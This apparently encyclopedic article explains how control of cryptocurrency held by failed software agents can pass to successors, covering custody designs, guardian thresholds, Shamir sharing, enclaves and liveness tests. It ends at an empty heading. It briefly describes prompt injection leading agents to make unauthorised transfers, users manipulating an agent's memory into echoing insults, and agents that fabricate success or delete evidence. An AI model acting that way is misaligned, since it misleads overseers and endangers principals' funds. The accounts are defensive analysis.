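# Passing control of assets from a failed software agent to a person or governing body

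## Software agents that hold assets, and why control may need to pass to someone else

Some software agents hold the cryptographic keys that move digital assets, and use them to trade, lend and pay for services. An agent here is a program, often one that runs on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If the agent crashes, runs out of funds or loses its principal, the assets can become inaccessible, or they can keep moving with nobody answerable for them.

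The remedy is to pass control to a successor, which may be a person, a committee, a voting body or another program. Someone or something must first detect the failure, and the successor then needs a working way to sign transactions for the assets. Engineers have studied parts of this problem for decades in distributed systems, and more recently in wallet recovery and cryptocurrency inheritance. Most designs made specifically for agents date from 2025 and 2026 and remain drafts or test-network prototypes.

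### How a program comes to hold money

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The Ethereum project's page *Ethereum accounts* says, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." The balance is recorded on the ledger under a public address. The private key is a secret number, 64 hexadecimal characters long on Ethereum, and whoever has it can move the balance. Wallet software picks this number at random, computes a public key from it, and derives the address from the public key. Anyone can check a signature made with the private key, but nobody can work back from the address to the key, because the computation runs in only one direction.

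Every change to the ledger requires a transaction signed by an account, as Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* explains. The network checks nothing about the signer except the signature, so a program that can use the key can pay and trade just as a person could. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, say this is why wallets suit agents, which have no legal identity to show a bank. But relying on the signature also means that if the key is lost, the balance stays visible on the ledger and no one can move it.

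Each transaction also costs a fee, payable in ether, Ethereum's own currency. *Gas and fees*, another page from the project, gives the formula:

fee = gas used × (base fee + priority fee)

Gas measures the computing work a transaction requires. The protocol sets the base fee, and the sender adds a priority fee, or tip, for the validators who assemble transactions into blocks. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei, it costs 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The base fee rises by up to 12.5% after each full block, so twenty full blocks in a row can multiply it more than tenfold. If the sender offers too little, the transaction may wait a long time or never go through, and the sender still pays the fee for a transaction that fails while running. An agent with a small fixed reserve of ether is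 most at risk of being unable to pay fees when the network is busy, which may well be when prices are moving and its positions need attention.

A single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account. The account's address is derived from that key, so the owner cannot change the key and keep the address. Ordinary accounts must also hold ether to pay fees, which Ethereum's page *Account abstraction* lists among the reasons to replace them. An agent that holds other tokens but no ether cannot send those tokens on its own.

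A smart-contract account has no private key. Code governs it, and the code can name several signers, impose a delay or replace one signer with another without moving the assets. *The road to account abstraction*, a note by Ethereum developers, lists the ability to change keys without changing wallets among the security benefits of such accounts. However, a contract acts only in response to a transaction, so if an agent stops working, somebody has to send one and pay the fee before the contract can transfer anything. EIP-7702, an Ethereum upgrade, lets an ordinary account run a contract's code, but the original key keeps power over the arrangement because it can authorise changing or clearing the link to that code.

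### Automation and independence

A wallet automates a software agent's transactions, so that a person need not approve each one, but it does not make the agent autonomous. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that it does, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes as a misconception. In AI research, autonomy means acting on perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. In writing about blockchains, it means resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off. The survey adds that automated payment does not need a blockchain, because programs can already use conventional financial systems.

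The distinction matters for a handover because the operator controls the program but may not control the money. Switching off a server stops the agent but leaves the balance where it was.

Spore.fun is an experiment with highly automated software agents. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing capacity, launched it publicly in December 2024 on Solana, another blockchain. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) follows the experiment through on-chain records, 17,214 social media posts by the original agent and two interviews with its developers. Each agent has its own wallet, sells its own token to raise money and uses the proceeds to pay rent for its computing. The program and its keys sit in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. An agent whose token reaches a valuation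 of $500,000 may produce offspring. An agent that does not reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, self-destructs, and any money left over goes to a communal treasury.

That last rule is a kind of succession plan in which a treasury receives the assets. However, it is triggered by a poor market result, not by a failure of the software. If the agent's own code has to carry out the sweep, an agent that has already stopped will never perform it.

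The experiment produced thirteen descendants over four further generations. On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still active, with $114,072 in its wallet. It was partly dependent on others. The developers had a kill switch, and they rewrote the launch procedure after automated traders wiped out early descendants by buying up their tokens. The social network X could also suspend the accounts through which the agents found buyers.

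Paying for itself is hard for any agent. Qu and colleagues write the condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is expected revenue over a day or a week and C is the total cost of model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition does not need a sponsor, but if it is tied to one host, it still stops when the host shuts it down, however much money it has.

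### An agent with a loan to look after

A hypothetical agent holds $100,000 in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each. It has locked $60,000 in a lending contract as security for a loan, and the other $40,000 is free. Once an hour it sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is running. It has one named owner and five guardians. The guardians' approval counts towards a transfer of control, but they cannot spend the assets alone.

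Suppose the loan is $40,000 of ether, which the agent has already passed to its owner. The lending contract lets any outsider close the loan once the debt reaches 80% of the security, and pays them a 5% reward for doing so. If the price of ether then rises by 20%, the debt reaches $48,000, exactly 80% of the $60,000 security. A working agent would act before that point. Adding $10,000 from the free stablecoins to the security would lower the ratio to about 69%.

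Suppose that the agent has stopped and nobody else can sign. An outsider repays the $48,000 debt and takes $50,400 of the security, which includes a $2,400 reward. The remaining $9,600 still belongs to the agent's account, as does the $40,000 that could have saved the loan. The owner has lost the $2,400 and cannot reach another $49,600, although no one has stolen it and anyone can look it up on the ledger. Real lending contracts use other thresholds and rewards. A steady ether price would only postpone the loss, because interest also adds to the debt.

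When a software agent fails and leaves tokens stuck, no outside party is likely to recover them. On-chain transactions are final, and Allen and colleagues note that a decentralised system has no platform operator who could suspend an agent or reverse a payment. Stablecoin issuers are a partial exception, since Circle and Tether can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. But a freeze stops tokens from moving, so it doesn't help an owner recover tokens that are already stuck.

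### Four failures, and what silence reveals

The simplest failure is that the agent stops because the process crashes, the hosting company closes the account, or the program hangs halfway through a task. Its heartbeats also stop, which indicates that the agent is no longer working. Some agents stop by design when they run out of money. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency news outlet Bankless described one such design, Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project named Conway. Automaton checks its wallet balance as part of its heartbeat routine, and its main loop ends when the balance hits zero.

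An agent can also be *stuck*, meaning that it runs but cannot act, perhaps because it has no ether left for fees or no network connection. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design built around a fictional standard dated 2035, describes an agent without fee money as frozen until someone tops up its wallet, which anyone can do. Whether a stuck agent's heartbeat stops depends on how the agent sends it. If each heartbeat is an Ethereum transaction, it stops when the agent runs out of ether. If it is an ordinary internet message to the guardians, it keeps arriving every hour while the loan gets closer to liquidation. A lost connection stops both kinds, and from outside it looks just like a crash. A few dollars' worth of ether could be enough to get the example agent working again, with no change of control.

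A *compromised* agent is more dangerous. A thief may have copied the key, or someone may have manipulated the agent's reasoning. Qu and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and list unauthorised transfers among the possible results. A milder case occurred with Spore.fun, whose agents stored every reply they received and drew on that memory when writing. Hostile users found that they could make an agent echo an insult by repeating it often enough. A manipulated agent keeps sending heartbeats, and a thief who has the key can sign them too, so a mechanism that waits for heartbeats to stop would not act while the $40,000 left the account.

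The remaining failure is the *orphaned* agent, which works well but whose owner is dead, gone or unreachable. Hu and Fangting observe that the blockchain does not record the change, and that no network rule distinguishes a wallet whose owner has died from one whose owner is asleep. Their standard is fictional, but this point rests on how blockchains work today. The example agent would keep managing its loan and sending 24 heartbeats a day, perhaps for years, with nobody to correct it if its behaviour drifted. Detecting this failure requires a test of the owner, because checks on the agent cannot show whether the owner is still there.

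Watching for silence therefore detects a stopped agent, detects a stuck one only under some arrangements, and does not detect the other two kinds of failure. It can also raise a false alarm, because a fault in the heartbeat channel silences a healthy agent. Failures can also combine. For example, an orphaned agent that runs out of ether a year after its owner's death does fall silent, but the only person who was watching for that silence is no longer there.

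### What counts as a transfer of control

Several remedies resemble a transfer of control but do less. Shutting down the agent, for example, only stops the program. That may be the right first step when the agent's reasoning has gone wrong, but the loan in the example still needs attention, and a thief with a copy of the key can still use it.

Cancelling a credential removes one party's power to sign without giving it to anyone else. A smart-contract account can drop a signer if its code allows it, but an ordinary account has no way to revoke its key. *ERC-4337 vs EIP-3074*, a technical note on competing account designs, describes a proposal, EIP-5003, that would let an ordinary account revoke its key and become a contract. Without such a mechanism, the owner of a leaked key can only use that key to try to move the assets elsewhere before a thief does.

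Restoring a backup key has the opposite defect, because it adds a signer without removing one. If the owner of the example agent loads a saved copy of the key into a new wallet, they can rescue the loan, but the old agent can still spend if it restarts. Their transactions may also conflict. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and executes only one per number, so a payment from the restarted agent can displace one from the owner.

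A full transfer of control lets the successor act, stops the failed agent from acting, and covers every asset. Suppose an agent's account holds $40,000 in free funds and $60,000 locked against a loan. If it is a smart-contract account, replacing the signer also transfers control of the loan, because the loan belongs to the address and the address stays the same. If it is an ordinary account, the successor can move the $40,000 out, but the $60,000 stays locked until someone deals with the debt. Some builders have planned for a handover from the start. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions an agent named tee_hee_he, whose makers sealed its credentials in a trusted execution environment (TEE) with a timed-release recovery window.

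Owning a registered agent does not by itself give control of its wallet. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public registry in which agents can find and assess one another. The later text of the Ethereum proposal represents each agent as a token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent, may sell it and may appoint others to manage its entry. The registry lists the agent's wallet separately. Quicknode, a blockchain infrastructure company, warns in its documentation that confusing the owner's address with the wallet's is a common source of bugs. A successor who received only the token could edit the example agent's registration and name a new wallet there, but could not move money from the old wallet to the loan.

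## Key custody arrangements and what each allows a successor to do

The custody arrangement, meaning how the agent, people and machines hold or share the power to sign, largely determines what a handover can achieve, because a successor can use only the powers that somebody set up before the agent failed. The successor can load a saved copy of the key if one exists, and guardians can name a new signer if the account's code allows it. If neither option is in place, the assets stay where they are.

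### Restoring a secret and restoring control

Secret-restoring recovery designs give back the same key, or the words or shares that produce it. Control-restoring designs leave the old key lost and change who is authorised, for instance by replacing the signer of a smart-contract account. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) draws this distinction in a review of 77 published recovery systems for cryptocurrency custody and related financial technology. It classifies 38 as secret-restoring, 16 as control-restoring and 16 as hybrids. Of the other seven, five extract keys or evidence from devices and two only set out requirements or models.

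Of the 77 systems reviewed, 46 keep the same secret or an equivalent one in use after a recovery, and 17 end with a new credential or a new controlling party. All 77 come from peer-reviewed papers and only one has reported evidence from operational use, so the counts describe what researchers have designed and are weak evidence about what wallet owners rely on.

A restored key is risky because every earlier copy still works. The failed agent may have left copies in its memory, a server backup or a log file, and a thief may have another. The safe course is to use the restored key only to move everything to a new account, but that takes time. Suppose a successor restores the example agent's key while the price of ether is steady. Ignoring interest and fees, they could exchange the $40,000 of free stablecoins for ether, repay the loan, withdraw the $60,000 of security and send it to a new address.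 Until the last transaction settles, anyone with an older copy can send the money elsewhere, including the $60,000 once repaying the loan has freed it.

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often explain how to recover a key but not whether to replace it, cancel old shares or move the funds afterwards.

### One key held by the agent

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary account whose private key is stored in a file the agent can read. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign transactions, and nobody can change which key controls the account. A thief who gets the key can take everything in the account. A successor can take over without the agent's help only if someone saved the key beforehand. MetaMask, a wallet maker, offers a version of this for agents in which the user supplies a recovery phrase, a list of words that encodes the key. The user can keep the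 phrase as a backup, but it won't help a successor if the user dies without passing it on.

The key is also exposed while the agent is working. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that agents read untrusted text and start other programs, any of which may be able to read secrets on the same machine. In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used AI tools already installed there to search for them. An agent's wallet key has the same weakness if it is kept in a readable file. According to a proposed standard for agent wallets, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the company hosting an agent can also steal its keys if the agent holds funds directly.

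### An owner key and a limited agent key

A smart-contract account can recognise two keys with different powers. On the TON blockchain, according to *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent creates its own key pair and the owner deploys a wallet that stores the owner's address and the agent's public key. The agent can spend anything in the wallet. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key or set it to zero, all without the agent's cooperation. If the example agent crashed, its owner could sign for the same account within minutes and add $10,000 to the loan's collateral.

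Someone who steals an agent's key can take everything in the agent's wallet but cannot access the owner's main wallet. TON advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose and describes the contracts as an unaudited developer preview.

*ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, lets each agent key work only between a start time and an end time. The owner can attach checks that run before and after every action, and only the owner can add or remove agents. The draft recommends but does not require that the owner's own access to the wallet always stay open, so an owner would have to check how a particular wallet handles this.

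The standard from Ethereum Improvement Proposals also limits what the agent can do with its key. The owner lists the contracts the agent may use, sets a maximum for each transaction and can add a daily maximum. With a limit of $5,000 a day, a thief who stole the example agent's key would need eight days to take the free $40,000. However, the same limit would stop a working agent from adding $10,000 to the loan's security in one day. The owner could avoid this by setting a separate, higher limit for payments to the lending contract.

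These designs work well when the agent fails and the owner is still there, but they do much less for an orphaned agent. Suppose the agent's key lasts 30 days and the owner dies on the first day. The agent keeps managing the loan until the key expires, and then nobody can sign. Expiry limits how long the agent can run unsupervised, but someone must still be able to take over the owner's key. The proposal ERC-8181 allows an account to own itself, and such an account has no outside owner to fall back on.

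Some companies run the wallet and replace the owner's key with an ordinary login. Coinbase offers an agent wallet with email login and spending limits for each session, and the agent never handles the private key. Circle's sessions last seven days, and logging in requires a code emailed to the owner. Anyone with access to that inbox can log in without the owner's help, including the agent, a successor who inherits the inbox, or someone who breaks into it.

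### Several separate signatures

A smart-contract account can also require several people or programs to sign, each with their own key. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of the three listed signers must approve a transaction. A thief with one key cannot move the assets, and the other two signers can vote to replace that key. If the agent is one of n signers and the rule requires k signatures, the other signers can act without it only when k is at most n − 1. A 2-of-2 account shared by an agent and its owner locks permanently if either key is lost.

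Requiring a second signature for every payment makes an agent slower and less independent. Guardians avoid this because they take no part in everyday payments and can only approve a change of signer. *ERC-7093* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard interface for such guardians. In its example, guardians A and B each have a weight of 30 and guardian C has 40. Approvals with a total weight of at least 50 start a recovery that takes effect after 24 hours, and approvals totalling 100 take effect at once. Any two guardians can therefore install a new owner key after a day, and all three can do it immediately. After the waiting period anyone can send the final transaction, so recovery does not require the failed agent to act.

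The account can cancel a recovery during the 24 hours, which protects the owner if the guardians act wrongly. But a thief who has stolen the key that controls the account can also cancel, so the only recovery the thief cannot block is the immediate one, which requires all three guardians. The proposal is still a draft with no reference implementation, and its security section contains only a note that the subject needs discussion.

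Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe two working products that offer guardian recovery. In the Argent wallet, a majority of guardians must approve a change, which then takes effect after 48 hours. In a recovery service from Safe, current signers can cancel a proposed change. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues also note that guardian recovery can reduce privacy, because a public ledger can reveal who the guardians are and that the owner is in trouble.

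### One key split into shares

An ordinary account accepts only one signature from one key, but several parties can hold that key between them. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose the key is 42 and any three of five guardians should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 15 and 7, and forms a curve that equals the key at x = 0:

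f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x² (mod 97)

Guardian 1 receives f(1) = 64, guardian 2 receives f(2) = 3, and guardians 3, 4 and 5 receive 53, 20 and 1. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three guardians can work back to its value at zero. For guardians 1, 2 and 3 the formula is:

3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236, which leaves 42 after division by 97

A different trio of guardians uses different multipliers. Two guardians together learn nothing about the key, because each possible key from 0 to 96 fits exactly one value of the third share. Schemes for real keys replace the modulus 97 with a number about 77 digits long.

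Rebuilding the key puts it on one machine, and whoever controls that machine then has the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes them as protocols in which the holders of shares produce a standard signature without ever reconstructing the key in one place. In the example, suppose signing a message involves multiplying the key by 5. Guardians 1, 2 and 3 each multiply their own share by 5 and keep the remainder after division by 97, which gives 29, 15 and 71. Combining these as before gives 3 × 29 − 3 × 15 + 71 = 113, which leaves a remainder of 16. Multiplying the key itself gives 5 × 42 = 210, which also leaves 16. Publishing the 16 alone would reveal the key, so real schemes add a one-time random number that the guardians also hold in shares. Ethereum's usual signature method needs further steps because it multiplies two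 secrets together.

The main advantage for a successor is that the address stays the same, even though the account is an ordinary one. If the example agent holds no more than two of the five shares, three guardians could sign for its loan and its free funds without its help. A thief could do nothing with a single share.

Replacing a signer cleanly is harder. The guardians can refresh the shares by adding a new random curve that equals zero at x = 0, say 10x + 4x². Guardians 1, 2 and 3 then hold 78, 39 and 22, which still combine to 42. A thief who has guardian 1's old share and the new shares of guardians 2 and 3 gets 3 × 64 − 3 × 39 + 22 = 97, which is zero modulo 97 and therefore the wrong key. But three old shares still produce 42, so refreshing works only if enough guardians delete their old shares, which nobody can verify. If three old shares may have leaked, the only remedy is a new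 key and a new account.

### How many guardians to require

The choice of threshold trades the risk that too few guardians respond against the risk that enough of them are corrupt. Suppose each of the example agent's five guardians responds in time with probability 0.9, and each is corrupt with probability 0.05. If they behave independently, the chance that at least k of them respond is

P = Σ C(5, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(5 − i), summed from i = k to 5

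where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i guardians from five. For three or more, this is 0.0729 + 0.32805 + 0.59049 = 0.99144. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 gives the chance that at least k are corrupt.

| Rule | Enough respond | Too few respond | Enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 99.954% | 0.046% | 2.259% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.144% | 0.856% | 0.116% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.854% | 8.146% | 0.003% |

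On these figures, 3-of-5 is the best choice unless one kind of failure is much worse than the other. Moving to 4-of-5 makes a failed recovery 7.29 percentage points more likely and a corrupt takeover 0.11 points less likely, which is worthwhile only if a takeover costs at least about 65 times as much as a failed recovery. In the example, a takeover costs at most $100,000. If the only harm from a failed recovery is a delay that lets the loan be liquidated, it costs $2,400, so the ratio is at most about 42, too low to justify the move. Moving to 2-of-5 makes sense only if a failed recovery costs more than 2.6 times as much as a takeover, which seems very unlikely because a takeover can result in the loss of all the assets.

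The assumption that guardians fail independently is optimistic. They may work for the same company, use the same wallet software or depend on the same cloud provider, and they can agree among themselves to steal. If there is also a 2% chance of an outage that makes all five unavailable, the 3-of-5 rule fails 2.8% of the time instead of 0.86%. A 1% chance that one attacker gains control of all five, perhaps through a flaw in shared software, raises the risk of a corrupt takeover from 0.12% to 1.1%. A higher threshold reduces neither of these added risks, because each event affects all five guardians at once.

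The figure of 0.9 also means little without a deadline. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues cite a field study in which 18 people each gave physical key shares to five confidants and later had to collect three of the five. The method was practical, but arranging the collection could take days or weeks. That may be acceptable for an inheritance, but a lending contract can liquidate a position in minutes. Guardians also become harder to reach over the years. If each is available with probability 0.7, the 3-of-5 rule succeeds only 84% of the time.

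### A key sealed inside an enclave

An agent can generate its key inside a TEE, also called an enclave, and never let it out. The chip can show outsiders which program is running by signing a report that contains a fingerprint of the program, a process called *attestation*. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. If everything works, only that program can sign with the key. This protects the key from the host and the developers, but it also prevents a successor from using it.

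Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with sole control of an X account and an Ethereum key created inside an enclave. The developers could not read the account credentials or the key, but they could cut the power to the single machine that ran the agent. To allow recovery, they programmed the agent to print the account credentials to a log seven days after launch. Nous Research describes this release only for the X account and says the Ethereum key never leaves the enclave. Because the program had to be running to print the credentials, a permanent machine failure before day seven would have prevented their release.

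If the program crashes but the chip and disk are intact, the same program can usually restart and decrypt its saved key. If the chip is destroyed, or the host refuses to switch it on, a copy of the disk is useless and the only key that could move the balance is unusable. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* explains that existing TEEs encrypt stored data with keys tied to one chip, so another enclave running identical code cannot decrypt it. A host could therefore demand payment for switching the machine back on.

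One remedy is to keep the key, or the means to decrypt it, outside the chip. Phala's dstack software runs programs in enclaves. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* contrasts keys that never leave one enclave with keys that a separate service issues to any enclave that passes attestation and runs an approved program. If the first machine disappears, a replacement can request the same key. An optional blockchain contract lists the approved programs, and changing the list requires several signatures and a delay. Whoever controls the list can in effect choose the agent's successor by approving a new program to use the old key.

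Recovery then depends on the service surviving. Phala's whitepaper describes two ways to protect the service's root key. In the first, every node holds a complete copy, so the key can be recovered from any surviving node, but a thief needs to compromise only one node to steal it. In the second, the nodes hold shares of the key under Shamir's secret sharing scheme, so a thief must compromise a threshold number of them.

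Turnkey, which runs wallets for other businesses, has a similar arrangement. According to AWS, Turnkey's enclave encrypts each wallet's seed under a key derived from a master Quorum Key, and stores the result in both a main and a disaster recovery database. Turnkey's *Disaster recovery* explains that a group of members hold shares of the Quorum Key, with spare shares kept offline in several locations. According to Turnkey's code documentation, a threshold number of members must check a new enclave's configuration and submit their shares before it can start work. Turnkey can therefore replace a lost enclave routinely, and a wallet would be lost only if the encrypted seed or too many of the shares were lost.

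With Coinbase, a successor mainly needs access to the developer's account. Coinbase's *Security* describes enclaves that have no permanent storage, decrypt private keys only internally, and sign requests that carry a valid credential called the Wallet Secret. A developer who loses the Wallet Secret can delete it and create another on Coinbase's website. A successor with access to the developer's account could also replace the secret without the agent, as long as Coinbase stays in business and accepts their login.

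### Weaknesses of enclaves

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives good reason to doubt that a sealed key stays secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. By matching recorded patterns against a dictionary of known ones, the researchers extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. On fully updated Intel machines, they extracted the key that supports attestation, which let them sign false reports for programs running without protection. This broke the guarantees of every application that relied on dstack.

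An attacker needs physical access, which an agent's host may well have. Intel has indicated that it cannot repair current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that AMD plans no fix because the company does not claim to protect against physical attacks.

A guarded data centre makes such attacks much harder, but users must then know where the chip is. An employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, found in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that attestation from Google's confidential virtual machines did not show that they were in a Google building. A machine in a basement could produce a report that looked the same. Amazon does sign attestations from its Nitro enclaves, but their security depends on trusting Amazon.

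*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with its current TEE design. These chips derive their attestation keys by hashing a secret seed repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer firmware, so that old firmware cannot compute a newer key. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then recovered the seed because the chip failed to protect it against certain changes. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its firmware, as the operator of a rented server usually can. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed.

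Forged attestation is especially serious for the key services that make enclaves recoverable. A service that gives an agent's key to any approved program could give it to an attacker who forges a report with that program's fingerprint. Splitting the root key among several nodes would not help if all of them accept the forgery. A key tied to one chip is safer because a forged report from another machine cannot unlock it. Chuang and colleagues note that several projects now check where a machine is, or accept only listed processors. If the list contains only the agent's current processor, the key cannot be recovered when that processor fails, so the owner has to add spare machines beforehand.

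Phala's *Key Management Protocol* assumes that enclaves can be compromised and tries to limit the damage. For an agent that holds money, the most useful way to do this is to make the sealed key replaceable. If the key is one authorised signer of a smart-contract account, and guardians outside the enclave can name another, losing the enclave means losing the key but not the assets. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan applies the same principle to agents' logins in a design that nobody has yet fully built. When an agent's work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent receives a new credential instead of a copy of the old hardware key.

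An ordinary account can get part of this benefit through EIP-7702, which lets it run a contract's code. If the owner sets up guardians in that code beforehand, the guardians can move the assets after the sealed key is lost. This arrangement protects the assets much less if the key is stolen, because the thief can use it to remove the code.

### Recovery keys stored for years

Backups and guardians' shares may sit unused for a decade, and the cryptography around them can weaken in that time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an Ethereum private key from its public key. Shamir's scheme would still hide the key from anyone with too few shares, since two shares in the example fit every possible key equally well. But the restored key would no longer be safe to use. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues warn that restoring an old secret can bring a vulnerable key back into use after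 an account has moved to newer cryptography. They recommend recording the algorithm with the backup and updating every guardian key and fallback key along with the main one.

NIST, the US standards agency, finalised its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography in 2024. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues, however, found no complete plan in the research they reviewed for moving working wallets or custody systems to such methods. An owner who stores a recovery key today therefore cannot assume that the current signature method will last as long as the backup. A smart-contract account can adapt to a change of method if its guardians can replace the signature method as well as the signer, whereas a key on a steel plate in a safe cannot be adapted.

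## What a liveness test measures

An agent is live if its program is running and can carry out the actions its job requires. Cao, Yang and colleagues' *Proof of Persistent Aliveness* similarly defines an industrial device as alive when it is operational and active. The agent with the $40,000 loan is live at noon if it can read the price of ether, decide to add security and get a transaction onto the ledger at that time.

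A liveness test checks for a signal from the agent, because outsiders cannot directly observe whether the agent is still able to act. Receiving the signal shows only that something capable of producing it was working at some moment within a known window. The signal is stronger evidence when few other things could have produced it and the window is short. A missing signal is harder to interpret, because the agent may have stopped or its message may have been lost.

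An agent can pass a liveness test and still behave badly. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, probes each program regularly and restarts those that do not respond. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), such a probe cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one if both return a success code. The failures it misses include bad plans, outdated actions caused by lost memory, errors that spread silently between agents, and agents that fabricate success or delete evidence.

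Liveness is also separate from whether an agent has its key, is solvent, or has a surviving principal. An agent can keep running after losing access to its key, and a thief can still use the key after the agent has stopped. An agent may be running with no money or have stopped with plenty left. An orphaned agent, whose principal is gone, is still live by any definition.

### Heartbeats

A plain heartbeat proves only that something sent a message. Cao and colleagues report that in Singapore's metro, the evacuation control system should receive a heartbeat from the train control system every 300 milliseconds, and that it starts an evacuation protocol if none arrives for 10 seconds, or about 33 missed heartbeats in a row. They warn that attackers can forge these messages.

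One-time passwords make forgery much harder. In earlier schemes that Cao and colleagues describe, a device starts with a secret number x₀ and applies a one-way function f to it n times, producing x₁ to xₙ. It first gives the verifier xₙ, then releases the other numbers in reverse order, one per heartbeat. The verifier applies f to each new number and checks that the result matches the number it received previously. Someone who has seen every released number cannot produce the next one, because that would mean running f backwards.

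Such a device might send a password every 30 seconds to a verifier that tolerates a gap of three minutes. An attacker could then switch the device off and restart it within that time without anyone noticing. Cao and colleagues prevent this by requiring each proof to contain the solution to a puzzle that takes a set amount of computing, so a device that has been off falls behind. For an agent, an unbroken series of solved puzzles would show that a processor had kept working, but the agent's own program could still have hung.

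The example agent's hourly heartbeat leaves a much longer gap. If the agent crashes one minute after sending a heartbeat, the guardians have no reason to suspect anything for another 59 minutes.

The destination of the heartbeat matters too. *Muslim* (2026) describes an Arabic voice service whose agent runs on a different machine from its website. The website keeps responding when the agent goes silent, so checking it would miss the failure. The agent therefore sends its heartbeat to a judge outside both machines. The service also recognises a degraded state, in which the agent is running but has not registered with the part of the system that carries the audio. A trading agent could similarly be running but disconnected from the blockchain.

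### Challenges with a deadline

A challenge requires a signature on a new message, such as a random number, by a deadline. A program could sign a year of dated heartbeats in advance, but it cannot sign a random number before the number exists. A pass therefore proves that someone was able to use the key after the challenge appeared.

*Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) describes a liveness test for people who share a wallet. Suppose a wallet needs the signatures of Alice, Bob and Carol, and Alice disappears. Bob and Carol post a challenge to her on a blockchain. If she does not answer within a set number of blocks, her silence counts as proof that she is unavailable, and the wallet no longer needs her signature.

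Bob and Carol could try to fake Alice's disappearance by cutting off her internet connection. The blockchain makes that difficult, because Alice needs to reach only a few of the network's many computers for her answer to appear on the public ledger. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018), a plain-language account of the design, calls her answer a "life signal".

The design assumes that someone who becomes unavailable stays unavailable. That is reasonable when someone dies or loses a key, but an agent can crash, miss a challenge and restart a minute later. An unanswered challenge is therefore evidence only that the agent was unavailable during that period.

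People may find challenges less burdensome than regular check-ins. In a discussion of *Succession-Controlled NFTs*, a draft Ethereum standard for passing on tokens when their owner dies or cannot act, one commenter objected to pinging an executor constantly and suggested a challenge instead. Another called continuous liveness monitoring "inherently unreliable over long time horizons". Regular check-ins burden a program less, since it can send a message every hour for years. Challenges save an agent transaction fees, but they detect a failure only if somebody sends one.

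### Evidence from an enclave

A heartbeat can carry an attestation from a TEE. Cyan and Ruderman's *ERC-8181*, the proposal for self-owning accounts, includes a dead man's switch that works with such evidence. Ethernal's *The Agent That Owns Itself* explains that the agent's software periodically calls a function named submitLivenessProof, attaching a TEE report, a signature or any other evidence that the recovery logic accepts. If the proofs stop for long enough, a nominated address can take over.

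The strength of the test depends on the deployment. Cyan and Ruderman recommend a trusted execution environment (TEE) but do not require one, and they label deployments without one "trust-dependent". If the only evidence is a signature, the test is an ordinary signed heartbeat. A thief who has copied the key but runs a different program should fail if the evidence includes a TEE report.

The report must also be recent. Zhang, Daian and colleagues note that TEEs have no trusted source of time, so the verifier should supply a random number for the enclave to include in the report. Otherwise, someone could store old reports and send them after the agent had stopped.

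Even a fresh and genuine report identifies only the code. The code stays the same when an agent reads a malicious instruction or hangs, so the report would not reveal either problem. If the agent sends its questions to a language model on another company's servers, the report does not cover that model. A forged report would pass this test even if no agent were running.

### Tests of real work

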